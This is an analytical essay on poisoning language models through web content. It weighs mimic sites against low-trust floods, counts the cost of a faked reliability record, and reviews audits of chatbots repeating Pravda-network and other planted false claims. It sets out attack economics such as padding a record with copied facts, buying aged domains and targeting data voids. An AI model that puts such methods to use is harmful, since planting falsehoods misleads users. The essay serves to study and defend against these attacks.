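| No record | Perfect mimic | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| Low-trust | Perfect mimic | 21 | 3 | 8 |

Without the bonus, the defender loses much of the protection against low-trust attackers and all of it against new sites with no record, but a mimic no longer has an advantage over unknown honest sources.

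The last row shows that the earlier suggestion, that a discount alone does the defender little harm, is true only if the discount doesn't fall on people who are telling the truth. An eyewitness who spells poorly and posts on a forum may be right. If the discount falls on that post, a mimic gains even though its own documents receive no bonus.

A blocklist is an extreme form of weighting by reliability. It gives known offenders no weight, but it treats a newly registered site like any other unlisted site. *TildeOpen LLM* describes training data that excluded sites on public blacklists and on the developers' own lists, along with the sanctioned domains mentioned earlier. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, which could catch propaganda from domains that no list yet includes.

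### What a good record costs

So far the reader has known how accurate each source is. In practice the reader has to estimate it from a record. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% seems equally likely at the start, a source with $s$ statements that turned out true and $f$ that turned out false has an estimated accuracy and weight of

$$a = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2} \qquad\qquad w = \ln\frac{s+1}{f+1}$$

After 18 true statements and no false ones, a source's estimated reliability is 19/20, or 95%. An attacker could copy 18 true statements from an encyclopedia in a few minutes, so a record of accuracy takes little effort to build and keep if nobody catches the lies that follow. Crowdsourcing attackers exploit the same weakness when they are honest on some tasks and cheat on others.

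One detected lie lowers the estimate from 95% to about 90% and the weight from 2.94 to 2.25. Restoring the estimate takes 19 more true statements. A mimic that tells 100 lies and wants to stay at 95% needs 1,918 true statements if the reader notices every lie, but only 208 if the reader notices one in ten. Copying even 1,918 facts takes little effort. To make the record hard to maintain, the reader would have to penalize a detected lie far more than this formula does, for example by ignoring the source from then on.

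Nobody marks a language model's sources right or wrong during pretraining, so a lie counts against a source only if it conflicts with other text in the training data. On an obscure subject there may be no such text, in which case the lie doesn't make the source look less reliable.

The formula assumes that each record belongs to one source, but many sources share signals such as a newspaper style. Suppose that honest publishers using this style are right 95% of the time, and that mimics, who are always wrong, produce a fifth of the documents written in it. The style's accuracy then falls to 76%. If the reader notices the lies, the style's weight drops from 2.94 to 1.15, and the honest publishers lose more than half of their influence along with the mimics. If the reader doesn't notice, the weight stays at 2.94 for both groups.

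### Signals that are expensive to fake

Economists study this kind of problem as costly signalling. In Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, employers can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. If education is easier for productive people to get, it can be worthwhile for them and not for others. A diploma then indicates productivity even if the courses taught nothing useful.

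The same condition applies to a reliability signal. Let $B$ be the value of the extra influence that the signal brings. The signal separates honest sources from mimics if

$$\text{cost to an honest source} < B < \text{cost to a mimic}$$

If a signal is easy for both reliable sources and mimics to produce, both will have it, and it won't help tell them apart. Formal style and correct spelling are now easy for both, whereas a label based on the crawler's records is harder for a mimic to obtain.

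In the example with 20 trusted documents, the attacker can use either 146 low-trust documents or 21 perfect imitations. Imitation is cheaper as long as each imitation costs less than about seven times as much as a low-trust document. An attacker with many claims to plant can spread one-time costs, such as buying an established domain, across those claims.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, used live websites to measure the effect of a more expensive signal, though only on chatbots that search the web. They invented 56 harmless false claims on subjects with almost no online coverage and published one page about each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success if it used the page's content or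 linked to the page.

| Where the page appeared | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domain more than six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| A new address that the researchers submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| A new address that they did not submit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pages succeeded in 31% of all answers. An established domain helped a lot with Gemini, somewhat with Sonar Pro and not at all with ChatGPT. This is only partly evidence about trust, because the established domain also had links from other sites and automatic indexing, and Guerra and colleagues didn't separate these advantages. The pages that never appeared in an answer may have been impossible to find.

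Marks of credibility that are easy to add to a page, such as statistics and citations, made no detectable difference. The researchers included them on 46 of the pages and left them out of the other 10. They could rule out a doubling of the odds of success, but not a smaller effect. This result fits the costly-signalling account, in which a feature that anyone can add should count for little. It would also fit if the chatbots ignored credibility and used whatever the search returned.

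Of the chatbots' answers that used or cited a planted page, 73% expressed no doubt about it. Sceptical questions led to more warnings but didn't reliably stop the chatbots from using or citing the pages.

### When copies count as independent

The attack succeeds only if the reader treats the attacker's 146 low-trust documents as separate pieces of evidence. If they are copies of one text and the reader counts them once, their total weight is 0.41 and the attack fails.

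Counting copies only once also reduces the weight of true reports. If 20 trusted newspapers all printed one news agency's report, their combined weight would be 2.94 instead of 58.9, and two mimics that seemed independent of each other would outweigh them.

Copying can also separate a text from its source's reputation. In a 2026 *Nature* study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large open collection of training text, for phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Only about 12% of them came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's summary of the study, *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. A developer who gave less weight to state outlets' domains would therefore have missed most of the matching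 documents.

Waight and colleagues also gave Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, additional pretraining on as few as 6,400 state-coordinated documents. On political questions about China, asked in Chinese, its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese media. The study didn't vary how credible the documents looked, so it doesn't show that trust contributed to the effect.

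Messing, who co-wrote the study, reports that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than the models in the original tests. Completing these phrases doesn't show that the models treat the claims as true, just as Llama 3.1's ability to reproduce the RT article didn't.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network of pro-Kremlin sites is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through the web. Researchers disagree about how well it works. The most widely cited figure comes from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a March audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

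NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: as an innocent question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from a malicious user trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in October 2025, found a much lower figure. The study put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims that reputable media had refuted, and five were about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

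| Audit | Answers | Repeated or supported the false claim | Linked to a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 33.55% | 12% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, October 2025 | 416 | 5% | 8% |

The audits differ much less in how often the chatbots linked to the network than in how often they repeated its false claims. This suggests the chatbots found the network's pages about as often in both audits, and that differences in questions and scoring explain much of the remaining gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes a ban that never happened, while the later audit asked whether he had banned it. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat. It published no separate results for innocent questions, so the audits can't be compared directly.

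Timing may also have contributed. The later audit's questions were asked on April 22, 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard publicly refuted some of the same claims. By then, a chatbot searching for those claims could find NewsGuard's corrections.

A much larger audit supports the lower estimate. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five leading models 6,000 automatically generated questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about narratives the Kremlin was promoting agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

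### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable material. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* applies the idea to chatbots, arguing that they cite Pravda because hardly anyone else has written about the subject, not because the network has manipulated them.

Their main evidence is which questions led to Pravda links. All 34 links came from NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and none came from the three questions on well-known claims. They argue that successful manipulation would have produced links across all kinds of question. They also note that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the same events, which doesn't look like a deliberate search for gaps in coverage.

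The 416 answers are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all 34 links came from five of the 13 questions, and Copilot supplied 28 of them. The two explanations are also compatible. In the weighted model, an attacker who publishes about everything succeeds first on subjects where truthful sources have the least total weight, so links would cluster on obscure subjects even if the network were trying to manipulate chatbots.

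False claims do appear much more often when researchers deliberately look for data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study for the Global Disinformation Index, drew its questions from subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media don't cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time, compared with 20% for Mistral. These rates are for the worst subjects and don't show how often ordinary users encounter such claims.

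But thin coverage doesn't explain every citation of a hostile source. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave about Latvia's 2026 election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often in answers about well-documented subjects, the opposite of what the data-void account predicts.

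Most of those citations were to official Russian media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. The answers were also generally factual. The data-void account may therefore hold for Pravda but not for state media in general. A well-known state outlet can rank highly in a Russian-language search on any subject, whereas an obscure site that copies its articles may appear only when there is little else to find.

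All of these audits tested chatbots that can search the web, so they provide little evidence about training. In April 2026 DFRLab reported finding about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. It couldn't test whether a model had learned their content, because most of the pages were newer than the training data of the model it used.

### Quantity or credibility?

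The Pravda network seems to depend mainly on publishing in quantity and on subjects that few other sources cover. According to NewsGuard, it published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, while its main English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. It writes nothing original. Blocking its known domains protects only temporarily, because it keeps adding new ones. In the weighted model, it resembles the attacker with many low-trust documents, who succeeds only on subjects that trusted sources don't cover.

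Publishing many articles can also bring some credibility. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that the network's sites were cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. *Link by link*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that 919 outside sites had pages linking to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. ISD suggests that writers searching for sources come across the articles because there are so many of them. The network may therefore acquire some of the signals of a trusted source without imitating one.

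Other Russian campaigns do rely on imitation. John Mark Dougan, an American who moved to Moscow, ran a network of 167 sites, some posing as local American newspapers with names such as the "Boston Times". In a 2024 audit by NewsGuard, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 31.75% of 570 answers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. NewsGuard found almost the same rate for Pravda a year later. The comparison is rough because the claims differed and the chatbots had changed, but it gives no sign that imitating newspapers worked better than flooding the web.

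A more recent audit of an imitator found a lower rate. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says the think tank Demos studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda body that presents itself as a human-rights organisation. About one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the Foundation's claims, and another 31% used them without naming the source. Demos also warns about false material on sites that look credible. None of these audits compared the same claim on a credible-looking site and a shabby one, so they don't measure how much the disguise contributed.

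In a data void, weighting sources against one another achieves little because no other source contradicts the attacker's claim. A reader who always picks the answer with the larger total weight will accept a claim from a single 60%-accurate document. Weighting becomes useful again if the reader withholds an answer until one is at least 95% likely to be right. The attacker then needs eight low-trust documents instead of one, although a single perfect mimic is still enough. Most of the models that Ahdritz and Kleiman tested did not withhold answers in this way.

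Removing the bad sources may not be enough either. When the GDI researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on search results from those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to 1. But the number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed between the two conditions (10 and 13 out of 34), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. The same claims may have reached Claude through sites that weren't on the list.
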